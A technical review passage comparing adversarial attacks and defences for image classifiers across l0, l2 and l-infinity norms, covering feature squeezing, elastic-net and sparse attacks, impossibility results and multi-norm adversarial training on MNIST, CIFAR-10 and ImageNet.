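None of the attackers in these tests knew that a filter was in place. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack to each squeezer.

Warren He and colleagues made the median filter part of the network, so that gradients passed through it. Rounding is harder to attack because a slight change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, which makes the gradient zero. They therefore searched on the network without rounding, and checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled the network. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

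For the combined detector, they followed the gradients of the unfiltered and median-filtered versions together and kept only images whose score was below the threshold. The attacks were untargeted, and the table gives their mean l2 distances.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Reduced colour depth | 3.86 (2 levels) | 0.945 (8 levels) |
| Median filter | 1.29 (3 by 3) | 0.205 (2 by 2) |
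| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. The median filter gave no protection against an l2 attacker who knew about it. Reduced colour depth gave some, raising the distance about threefold on MNIST and more than fourfold on CIFAR-10.

The figure of 0.945 is probably too high. An image that gets past the combined detector must produce similar probabilities before and after rounding, so in most cases it should fool the rounded network too. He and colleagues found such images at an average distance of 0.601. Their search against rounding alone most likely missed closer examples, as expected of a search without usable gradients.

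Xu and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack on their own MNIST network, with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. It succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted, 44% when targeted at the next class and 24% when targeted at the least likely class. They object that He and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, and that many of the altered digits looked unrecognisable or suspicious. When Xu and colleagues clipped each pixel's change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

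The objection about size is reasonable for MNIST, where an l2 distance of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 black pixels white. It is weak for CIFAR-10, where the distance was only 0.601. The clipping test is also weak evidence, because the attack minimises l2 distance, and trimming its changes to an l-infinity limit shows little about what an attack designed for that limit would find.

Xu and colleagues also varied the filter's cut-off between black and white at random to make it unpredictable. This reduced the three success rates to about 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who prepared for three cut-offs at once raised them to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%, with larger changes to the images.

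### Changing the search while holding the norm fixed

An evaluator can test whether a defence resists attacks in a given norm, or only blocks one search, by trying a different search in the same norm. Distillation fails this test in l0. JSMA did not defeat it, but the repaired saliency map attack and the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack both did. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed to change only 19 pixels, compared with 16 without distillation.

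Varying κ gives an even narrower test, because it changes only where the search stops. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack on the combined detector without giving the attack any information about the filters. They started at κ = 10, the value that Xu and colleagues used. The table shows how often the untargeted attack fooled the network and escaped detection.

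| | κ | Success rate | Mean l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Much of the detector's success against the l2 attack therefore came from the choice of κ, and the same is likely true of an earlier result. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) left the attacks at their default settings, with κ at 0, so the search ended at the decision boundary. A 2 by 2 median filter then restored 88% of the targeted l2 examples on MNIST. In their later tests, with more confident examples and a different network, the same filter restored 51%.

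The reverse test changes the norm and keeps the search as similar as possible. Sharma and Chen also ran a version of the l2 attack with an added penalty on l1 distance, which favours sparser changes. On MNIST at κ = 20, this version escaped the detector 80% of the time, compared with 15% for the plain l2 attack, although its mean l2 distance was only slightly larger (2.77 against 2.47). The two versions used different optimisers, which may explain some of the difference, but the results suggest that detection depended on the shape of the change as well as on κ.

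None of these attempts to defeat the detector minimised l0 distance. Sharma and Chen used l2, a mix of l1 and l2, and l-infinity, while He and colleagues used l2. Their results show that the median filter does not stop faint changes. An adaptive l0 attack would be needed to settle whether the filter stops an attacker who can change only a few pixels and knows that it targets isolated dots.

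## Why need robustness in one norm not carry over to the other?

Suppose that a defence works in l2, meaning that no adversarial example exists within the l2 budget. The network may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels, because an l0 limit permits changes that exceed that budget.

### How many pixels an l2 budget covers

Changing k grey-scale pixels moves an image by an l2 distance of at most √k, so a network that labels the image correctly everywhere within that distance also resists every change to k pixels or fewer. On MNIST, robustness within an l2 distance of 1 protects against any change to one pixel, and a distance of 2 protects against changes to four. JSMA changed an average of 32 pixels in its original tests, and protecting against every change of that size in this way would require robustness within a distance of 5.7.

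With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing one colour pixel can move an image by an l2 distance of up to √3, or about 1.73. Even a mid-grey pixel, which has the least room to change, moves 0.87 when an attacker turns it black or white. Both distances exceed 0.5, a common l2 budget on CIFAR-10, so a network that is robust within that budget could still be fooled by a change to a single pixel, though one pixel may not be enough. Allowing any change to 24 colour pixels would take a budget of about 8.5, or 17 times the usual one.

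Robustness in l0 does not protect against faint changes to every pixel. For example, a classifier might have a margin of 33 that falls by exactly the total amount the attacker moves the pixels, where each pixel can move by at most 1. No change to 32 pixels can bring the margin to zero. But if the image has 784 pixels, moving each by about 0.042 does so, at an l2 distance of 1.18. With 3,072 values, moving each by 0.011 is enough, and the l2 distance is 0.60. Each fourfold increase in the number of values halves the l2 distance, while an attacker who changes as few values as possible still has to change 33.

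### Two classifiers with the same l2 distance

An attack may need the same l2 distance to fool two small linear classifiers but have to change a different number of pixels in each. The concentrated classifier uses two pixels, with weights of 4 and 3. The spread classifier uses 25 pixels, each with a weight of 1. Both have a margin of 2 on the image, and every pixel is mid-grey, so its value can change by up to 0.5 in either direction. As in the earlier examples, the attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero.

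The best l2 attack on the concentrated classifier moves the two pixels by 0.32 and 0.24. This lowers the margin by 4 × 0.32 + 3 × 0.24 = 2, at an l2 distance of 0.4. The best l2 attack on the spread classifier moves all 25 pixels by 0.08, which also lowers the margin by 2 at a distance of 0.4.

An l0 attacker moves each chosen pixel by the full 0.5. On the concentrated classifier, changing the pixel with weight 4 is enough, because it lowers the margin by 4 × 0.5 = 2. On the spread classifier, changing a pixel lowers the margin by only 0.5, so the attacker needs to change four.

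| Smallest successful change | Concentrated (4 and 3) | Spread (25 weights of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1 | 4 |
| l1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| l2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| l-infinity | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The two classifiers look equally robust to an evaluator who measures only l2, but the spread classifier is four times as robust in l0 and l1, and the concentrated one is more than three times as robust in l-infinity.

The general rule follows from how each attacker can best lower the margin. Let m be the margin, wᵢ the weight of pixel i, and r the room that each pixel has to move. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of l2 length D lowers the margin by at most D times the Euclidean length of the weights, and a change in proportion to the weights achieves this. With k pixels, the attacker does best by moving the k pixels with the largest weights as far as they can go. Therefore

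smallest l2 distance = m / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

smallest l0 distance = the smallest k for which r × (sum of the k largest |wᵢ|) ≥ m

The l2 formula holds as long as no pixel has to move farther than r. So for a given margin, l2 robustness depends on the Euclidean length of the weight vector, while l0 robustness depends on the sum of the few largest weights.

The smallest l2 and l0 distances constrain each other only loosely. Consider a linear classifier on 784 pixels that each have room to move by 1, and suppose the smallest l2 distance is 1.76, the average that the Carlini-Wagner attack reached on MNIST. The smallest l0 distance is then at least 4, as for the digit considered earlier, and at most 50. The upper bound holds because the pixel changes in an l2 change of 1.76 add up to at most about 49.3, reached when every pixel moves by 0.063, and 50 full changes to the most influential pixels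 have at least as much effect.

For a neural network, the gradient of the margin replaces the weights. This makes the l0 rule less reliable than the l2 rule, because gradients predict the effect of large steps poorly, as they did for JSMA.

### Does stopping the l2 attack stop the others?

Carlini and Wagner advise developers to establish robustness in l2 because "a defense that prevents our L2 attack will prevent our other attacks". Whether the quoted claim is right depends on what "prevents" means.

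In the strict sense, a defence prevents the l2 attack if the attack finds no adversarial example at any distance. The l0 attack then fails too, because it starts by running the l2 attack on all the pixels. The l-infinity attack lowers the same loss f by gradient descent, though it does not call the l2 attack. It also penalises any pixel change above a threshold, which starts at 1. No change can exceed 1, so the first round only has to lower f, and a network that makes the gradients of f useless will normally defeat this attack too.

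The strict claim has a small gap even for l0. The l0 attack can raise the constant c to about 10¹⁰, whereas the nine default values in Carlini's l2 program go no higher than 100,000. In principle, a defence could therefore stop the l2 program merely because c was too small.

If the l2 attack fails completely, that is little evidence of robustness. The attack has no distance limit, and an ordinary picture of the target class already gets the target label, so a perfect search would always succeed. Complete failure therefore means that the defence has blocked the search. The l0 attack relies on the same search, so it fails too, but adversarial examples with a few changed pixels may still exist.

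More often, a defence merely raises the l2 distance, and then the claim is false. Suppose a developer replaces the spread classifier with one that uses a single pixel of weight 4 and has the same margin of 2. The smallest l2 distance rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so an l2 attack with a budget of 0.45 could succeed against the old classifier but always fails against the new one. But an attacker now needs to change only one pixel instead of four.

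Defensive distillation had a less drastic effect, but it still changed the two distances by different amounts. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the mean l2 distance more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36, while the mean number of changed pixels rose by only a quarter, from 5.9 to 7.4. Their attacks still succeeded on every image.

### How little the l2 and l-infinity balls overlap

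The set of all changes within a given distance is called a ball, whatever its shape. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) compare l2 and l-infinity balls of equal volume. With two pixels, the l-infinity ball is a square and the l2 ball is a circle, and they share about 90% of their area. Araujo and colleagues prove that the shared fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows.

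On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity ball of radius 0.031 has about the same volume as an l2 ball of radius 0.83. If each of the 3,072 values changes by a random amount between −0.031 and 0.031, the l2 length of the change is typically 0.99. With so many values, this length hardly varies, so almost no such change fits in the l2 ball. A random change from the l2 ball usually falls outside the l-infinity ball too, because roughly 120 of its values exceed 0.031 in magnitude.

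The published figures for the overlap are too small. Araujo and colleagues give bounds of 10⁻¹⁴⁴ for MNIST and 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ for CIFAR-10, but their proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality, uses 2/3 as the mean square of a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The correct value is 1/3, which gives a bound of less than one in a million for MNIST and about 10⁻²⁶ for CIFAR-10, so the overlap is still negligible.

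Attackers don't choose changes at random, however. When Araujo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, 70% of its adversarial examples lay inside both balls. The attack looks for the smallest change, and small changes tend to fit inside both. Any change with an l2 length of up to 0.031, for example, also satisfies the l-infinity limit. After adversarial training in l-infinity, only 29% of the examples lay inside both, and most were in the region that the training did not cover. PGD with an l2 limit of 0.83 made changes of the full length allowed, and none of its examples lay inside the l-infinity ball, even on the undefended network.

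Araujo and colleagues conclude that a defence for one norm cannot offer good protection in the other. The volume argument supports a weaker conclusion, that robustness inside one ball guarantees almost nothing about the part of the other ball that lies outside it. Their own l-infinity training gave some protection outside the l-infinity ball, since the trained network kept 37% accuracy under the l2 version of PGD, compared with zero for the undefended network.

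They add that the theorem extends easily to any two norms, but it cannot extend to l0. Changes to at most k pixels have no volume in the space of all changes, just as a line has no volume in a room. No l2 ball can therefore match their volume, so the overlap between l0 and l2 has to be derived from the distances worked out above.

### When no classifier can resist both kinds of change

A small overlap does not settle whether a better classifier could resist both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for one simple type of data, no classifier can resist both.

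Each example in their data has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d and α is a positive constant. Each weak feature alone is nearly useless for predicting y, but the sum of all d can predict it well.

If p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02. The strong feature then gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of the sum of the weak features gives it 97.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the strong feature by changing it by 2, or make the weak features look as if they came from the other class by shifting each of them by 0.04. The sizes of these changes depend heavily on the norm.

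| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the strong feature | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse all the weak features | 10,000 | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |

In the theorem, one attacker has an l-infinity budget of 2η, which is 0.04 here, and another has an l1 budget of 2. Any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, so their average is at most 50%, no better than that of a classifier that always answers +1. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

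The proof uses an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. This input could be an example of class +1 whose weak features were reversed by the l-infinity attacker, or an example of class −1 whose strong feature was reversed by the l1 attacker. Both attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any label the classifier gives is right for one class and wrong for the other. The same holds when the two groups of features point the other way, and more training data or a larger network would not help.

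The result holds only if the l-infinity budget is large enough to reverse the weak features and the l1 budget is large enough to reverse the strong one. It also depends on the data, and real images do not divide so neatly into two groups of features. Tramèr and Boneh say that such simple data need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They also describe settings with the same kind of data in which a classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 attacks.

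Besides l-infinity and l1, the theorem covers pairs of norms lp and lq where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is less than 2, such as l1.5 and l3. It does not cover l2, which pairs with itself, or l0, which is not a norm. Reversing all the weak features takes a perturbation of size 2α in l2, however many there are. In any lp norm with p greater than 2, that size shrinks towards zero as d grows, while reversing the strong feature always takes a perturbation of size 2. Tramèr and Boneh cite a separate proof by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell of a trade-off between l-infinity and l2 robustness on data spread over two concentric spheres.

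The l1 attacker in Tramèr and Boneh's proof changes only the strong feature, so an l0 attacker who may change one feature by up to 2 can do the same. On this data, robustness to small l-infinity changes therefore also conflicts with robustness to a change in a single feature, though Tramèr and Boneh do not draw this conclusion.

The same reasoning gives a conflict between l0 and l2 robustness if the weak features are less informative. With α = 0.45, the sum of the weak features gives the right label only 67% of the time, and reversing them takes an l2 change of 0.9. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands an l2 change of this size, because the feature has to move by at least 1 to change sign, but it fails when an attacker changes that one feature by 2. A classifier that adds up the weak features is barely affected by a change of 2 in one of them, but it fails under the l2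 attack. No classifier can do well against both attacks, because its two accuracies again add up to at most 100%. This inference about artificial data shows that l0 and l2 robustness can conflict, but not that they do on photographs.

### Why l-infinity training makes gradients sparse

Adversarial training could also push a network towards one of these kinds of classifier. Researchers had noticed that adversarially trained networks often have sparse gradients, meaning that the output depends noticeably on only a few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their saliency maps show the gradient itself, which is simpler than the score JSMA computes.

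How much damage a small change can do depends on the norm that limits it. With an l-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With an l2 budget of ε, the attacker can lower the margin by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore acts like a penalty on the l1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute values. Statisticians have long used such penalties to drive many weights to zero.

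The concentrated and spread classifiers have weights of the same Euclidean length, 5, but their absolute weights add up to 7 and 25 respectively. An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.08 can lower the concentrated classifier's margin from 2 to 1.44 and the spread classifier's from 2 to 0. Training against l-infinity attacks would therefore favour the concentrated classifier, while training against l2 attacks would favour neither.

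Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the numbers of training images and neurons grow without limit, while the attack budget and the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrink to zero at comparable rates. In the limit, training selects a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss on unaltered inputs and, among those that do, minimises the average size of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. For l-infinity attacks, the gradient's size is measured by the l1 norm.

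The theorem applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard method only for certain losses. It does not cover deep networks or the fixed budgets that developers use. Lunk and colleagues tested for the effect in deep networks by measuring their gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training with larger l-infinity budgets gave sparser gradients, both by the share of entries below a threshold and by the Hoyer measure. Neither l2 adversarial training nor weight decay raised the Hoyer measure, as one would expect if the l1 penalty causes the sparsity.

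They tested no l0 attacks, so any conclusion about them is again an inference. If two networks have the same margin and gradients of the same Euclidean length, the one with the sparser gradient should fail after fewer pixel changes, as the concentrated classifier does. This suggests that l-infinity training could make a network easier to fool by changing a few pixels.

But the penalty also makes the gradient smaller, which makes l0 attacks harder. If training halved the concentrated classifier's weights to 2 and 1.5 and left its margin at 2, moving both pixels by the full 0.5 would lower the margin by only 1.75. No l0 attack could then succeed, even though the weights would be just as concentrated as before. The theory does not predict which effect is stronger in a trained network.

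## How do models trained against one norm fare against the other?

Adversarial training against one norm usually gives some protection against attacks in another. The amount depends on the budgets in both norms, and the protection can vanish when an attacker may make much larger changes than those used in training. An early, well-known network for handwritten digits gained no protection in the other norm.

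### The l-infinity-trained MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it still classified about 89% of digits correctly under their strongest l-infinity attack. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the smallest l2 and l0 changes they found that fool this network are "as small as for undefended networks".

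They ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest successful change, because any single attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that would succeed. Some of the attacks use only the network's labels, so gradient masking doesn't affect them. One of these, the Pointwise Attack, minimises l0. It turns random pixels black or white until the label changes, then restores altered pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Like the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack, it starts with more changed pixels than it needs and reduces the number.

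The dataset is probably the cause. Most MNIST pixels are completely black or white, and Schott and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar l-infinity robustness. A change of up to 0.3 cannot move such a pixel past the cut-off of 0.5. A network can therefore pass the l-infinity test by ignoring small changes to each pixel, without getting any better at recognising the shapes of digits.

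Rounding each pixel to black or white doesn't stop an l0 attacker, because it can't undo a full flip. It also doesn't stop an l2 attacker who concentrates the change on a few pixels. The smallest l2 change that flips k pixels moves each one by 0.5, just to the cut-off, and has a length of 0.5 × √k. For eight pixels, that length is only 1.41. A change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels has a length of 8.4, but rounding removes it entirely if the digit is purely black and white.

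Schott and colleagues also built a classifier that is trained without adversarial examples. It has a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each model for the closest match and picks the digit whose model scores highest. The score depends on the squared l2 distance between the image and the match, so it changes only gradually as the image changes. They report state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST in l0, l2 and l-infinity, but the ranking in l-infinity depends on the perturbation budget. The network of Mądry and colleagues does better at 0.3, the budget it was trained with, while a version of the new classifier that rounds its input does better at 0.35.

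### The elastic-net attack

An attack on a network that ignores faint changes should make a few larger ones. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, designed an attack that does this by adding an l1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack. The elastic-net attack (EAD) tries to

minimise ‖δ‖² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where ‖δ‖₁ is the l1 length of the change and β sets how much it counts. With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack. Sharma and Chen later used the l1 penalty against feature squeezing.

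In the earlier two-pixel example, the gap between the true class and the target was 3 − 4a − 3b, and the l2 attack closed it with a = 0.48 and b = 0.36. With an l1 penalty of weight β = 1 added, the best solution is a = 0.54 and b = 0.28. At β = 4.5, b reaches zero and the attack changes only the first pixel, by 0.75. The l1 penalty rises by the same amount for every unit of change in any pixel, so adding it shifts the change toward the pixels that have the most effect per unit.

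After each gradient step, EAD restores every pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks every larger change by β. Chen and colleagues needed this step because adjusting β had little effect when they used Carlini and Wagner's change of variables. On an ordinary MNIST network with the easiest targets, raising β from 0 to 0.0001 cut the mean l1 distance from 14.0 to 12.8 and left the l2 distance at 1.37.

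The resetting step removes faint changes that would have no effect on a network that rounds pixel values. EAD should therefore work better than a plain l2 attack against an l-infinity-trained MNIST network, although this is an inference from how the attack works.

### Between l2 and l-infinity on CIFAR-10

Rounding pixels to black and white can't protect a network that classifies photographs, because photographs have many intermediate brightness levels. Araujo and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one against l-infinity changes and one against l2 changes, then attacked both with 20 steps of PGD at l-infinity and l2 budgets of equal volume.

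| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, l-infinity 0.031 | PGD, l2 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Against l-infinity | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| Against l2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |

Each network is the most accurate under attacks in the norm it was trained against, but much of the protection carries over to the other norm. Under the l-infinity attack, the l2-trained network is only six points behind the l-infinity-trained one. Under the l2 attack, the l-infinity-trained network is 15 points behind the l2-trained one but still far ahead of the ordinary network. All of the robust accuracies may be too high because PGD ran for only 20 steps.

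They also report that the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack reduced the accuracy of both trained networks to zero. That attack has no limit on how far an adversarial example can be from the original image, and they state budgets only for bounded attacks. Unless they discarded examples with perturbations larger than 0.83, the zero means only that the attack found adversarial examples at some distance, and it isn't comparable with the 37% and 52% in the table.

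### A few pixels on CIFAR-10

How well l2 training protects against l0 attacks is harder to predict, because completely changing one colour pixel can exceed the usual l2 budget of 0.5. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports pixel attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks. Nine come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and of these, five were trained against l-infinity attacks and four against l2 attacks. Two more, sAT and sTRADES, were trained against changes to a few pixels, and the last had ordinary training.

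The main test lets the attacker change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels to any colour. It uses a new attack, gradient-guided random search, along with sparse-AutoAttack, a set of three attacks that succeeds if any of them fools the classifier. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly under all of these attacks.

| Training | Number of networks | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
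|---|---|---|
| Against l-infinity | 5 | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| Against l2 | 4 | 3.9% to 11.1% |
| Against l0 (sAT) | 1 | 31.9% |
| Against l0 (sTRADES) | 1 | 56.3% |

At this budget, neither l2 nor l-infinity training gives much protection, and it is unclear which is better. Two research groups each supplied a pair of networks with the same design, one trained against each norm. In one pair, the l-infinity version kept 4.2% accuracy and the l2 version 3.9%. In the other, the l-infinity version kept 2.6% and the l2 version 6.2%.

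The results are very different at smaller budgets. The next table shows results for one network of each kind under sparse-AutoAttack alone. The networks have similar but not identical designs.

| Pixels changed | Ordinary | l-infinity-trained | l2-trained | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% | 59.2% |
| 15 | not tested | 10.8% | 13.2% | 47.2% |
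| 20 | not tested | 6.3% | 4.7% | 35.2% |
| 30 | not tested | 0.7% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

When an attack changes five pixels, the l2-trained network is ten times as accurate as the ordinary one. Training with an l2 budget of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any robustness to changes this far outside the budget, but it still made the network more robust to them.

Results in l2 and l0 agree when the pixel budget is small, and an l2-trained network is more robust than an ordinary one at five or ten pixels. But at 20 or 30 pixels, a network that resists l2 attacks well has almost no robustness. The order of the l2-trained and l-infinity-trained networks also reverses between 15 and 20 pixels, although the difference at 20 disappears when the new attack is added to sparse-AutoAttack.

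Theory left open whether the sparser gradients from l-infinity training help an l0 attack more than their smaller size hinders it. The five-pixel result suggests that the smaller size matters more on CIFAR-10, where the l-infinity-trained network kept 44.3% accuracy and an ordinary network of the same design kept 5.7%. The two networks may differ in more than the norm, because the robust one comes from work on training with generated images.

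### A few pixels on ImageNet

The ImageNet networks in the same preprint include one with ordinary training and four with l-infinity training. None had l2 or l0 training, so the results don't allow a ranking of the three norms. Each image has 50,176 pixels. The table again gives the share of images that survived both the new attack and every attack in sparse-AutoAttack. Lead researchers' names are in brackets.

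| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity (Salman) | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity (Wong) | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18, l-infinity (Salman) | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| XCiT-S12, l-infinity | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

Among the three networks with the ResNet-50 design, l-infinity training made almost no difference at 20 pixels and added about four points at 50. XCiT-S12, a transformer, did much better. The comparison includes no XCiT with ordinary training, so its advantage could come from the design, the training or both. The percentages also count against a network any images it mislabelled before the attack, which puts networks with lower ordinary accuracy at a disadvantage.

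*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also measures how unevenly the gradient spreads its predicted effects over the pixels, using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few pixels have much larger values than the rest. On CIFAR-10, kurtosis was 20 for the ordinary network, 19 to 31 for the l-infinity-trained ones and 11 to 14 for the l2-trained ones. On ImageNet, it was 55 for the ordinary network and 128 to 410 for the l-infinity-trained ones. These results broadly fit what Lunk and colleagues found.

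However, completely changing a pixel with a steep gradient did not always help the attacker. On two of the l-infinity-trained ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing one of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 or 0.08, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. These measurements come from images that an attack had already partly altered, but they show why a sparse gradient alone is a poor guide to l0 robustness.

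### Training against changes to a few pixels

Adversarial training needs an attack fast enough to run at every training step. Fast l0 attacks are hard to design because the changes an l0 limit permits do not form a convex set. Under a limit of one pixel, for example, an attacker may change pixel A or pixel B, but the average of those two changes alters both pixels and breaks the limit. Ordinary PGD therefore works badly, because it moves gradually through the permitted region.

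Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, split the change into two parts. One part holds the amount by which each pixel would change, and the other is a mask that selects the pixels to change. Their attack, sPGD, repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the amounts with gradient steps, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
2. Use the gradient to update a score for each pixel.
3. Select the k pixels with the highest scores and leave the others unchanged.
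4. If the selection has stayed the same for three steps and the attack still fails, give the pixels new random scores.

The sAT defence is adversarial training with this attack. sTRADES also trains with the attack but uses the TRADES loss, which combines the ordinary loss on unaltered images with a penalty when the network's outputs for the original and altered images differ. Both networks tested above were trained with a limit of 120 pixels, six times the limit in the main test.

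*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes sAT and sTRADES as the most effective methods against sparse changes, and presents evidence that the loss surface is "markedly more craggy" in l0 training than in training against the other norms. Using a one-step attack to save training time risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only that weak attack.

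Even after training with many steps, a network can resist the training attack much better than others. With a budget of 20 pixels, sAT kept about 75% accuracy under sPGD but 35.2% under Sparse-RS, the random search of Croce and colleagues. sTRADES kept at least 80% under sPGD and 61.4% under Sparse-RS. Both attacks use the same norm and budget, so the gap comes entirely from how they search. On these two networks, pixels that the gradient ranked higher tended to be worse choices for the attacker, which weakens sPGD but doesn't affect a random search. Testing sAT only with its training attack would overstate its true robustness by more than a factor of two.

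The 2026 preprint includes no l2 attacks on sAT or sTRADES. Robustness to l0 attacks, which change only a few pixels, does not guarantee that a model will resist faint changes across the whole image.

### Training on JSMA examples

Combey and colleagues tried a simpler l0 defence on MNIST. They generated 20,000 adversarial examples with JSMA, 2,000 for each class, added them to the training images and trained a new network. They then did the same with their Weighted and Taylor variants of JSMA. Unlike the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, this method does not generate new adversarial examples as the network learns.

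The table gives the success rate of each targeted attack when it may change up to 14.5% of the pixels.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on JSMA examples | Trained on Weighted JSMA examples | Trained on Taylor JSMA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 87.4% |

The defence barely reduced accuracy on unaltered digits, from 99.5% to about 99.3%. Successful Taylor JSMA attacks changed an average of 52.8 pixels on the network trained with JSMA examples, up from 35.5 on the ordinary network. But the attack still succeeded 85% of the time against the defended network.

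Some of the improvement may be chance. JSMA's success rate differed by about nine percentage points between two ordinary networks that Combey and colleagues trained, which is as large as the drop from the defence. The fall of almost 14 points for Taylor JSMA is better evidence that the defence helped, because that attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on both ordinary networks.

All three attacks in this test are versions of JSMA, and Combey and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack only on undefended networks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of the digits that were still classified correctly would have been misclassified under a better l0 attack. It also includes no l2 attack on the defended networks.

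### Training against several norms at once

A developer who expects attacks in more than one norm can include all of them in training. Chen and colleagues report that joint training on l1 and l2 examples made networks more resilient than training on one kind. For each image, the developer can run one attack per norm and combine the losses in two ways:

- The average loss trains on the mean of the losses from all the attacks.
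- The worst-case loss trains only on the attack that does the most damage to that image.

In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, the worst-case version looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over norms p of max over δ permitted in norm p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

and the average version replaces "max over norms p" with the mean over norms. Tramèr and Boneh studied both. Araujo and colleagues tested the worst-case loss and a variant of the average that picks one of the two norms at random for each image. On CIFAR-10, random choice gave 40% robust accuracy under l-infinity PGD and 55% under l2 PGD, while the worst-case loss gave 37% and 50%. Both networks labelled 80% of unaltered images correctly, five points fewer than those trained against one norm, and training took two days instead of one.

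Random choice was three points less accurate than the model trained only against l-infinity attacks and three points more accurate than the one trained only against l2 attacks. Araujo and colleagues consider mixed training of little practical use because the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to zero. They prefer to combine l-infinity training with random noise added to each input, which kept accuracy at 39% or higher under every attack. If the Carlini-Wagner attack was run without a distance limit, that preference has little support, because random choice kept accuracy at 40% or higher under the two PGD attacks.

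Later methods combine the norms differently. Multi steepest descent (MSD), by Maini, Wong and Kolter, builds a single attack for training. At each step, the attack tries one move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so one perturbation can combine moves from several norms. Extreme-norm training (E-AT), by Croce and Hein, trains only against l1 and l-infinity, which avoids computing an l2 attack. RAMP, by Jiang and Singh, trains the network to produce similar logits under attacks in different norms.

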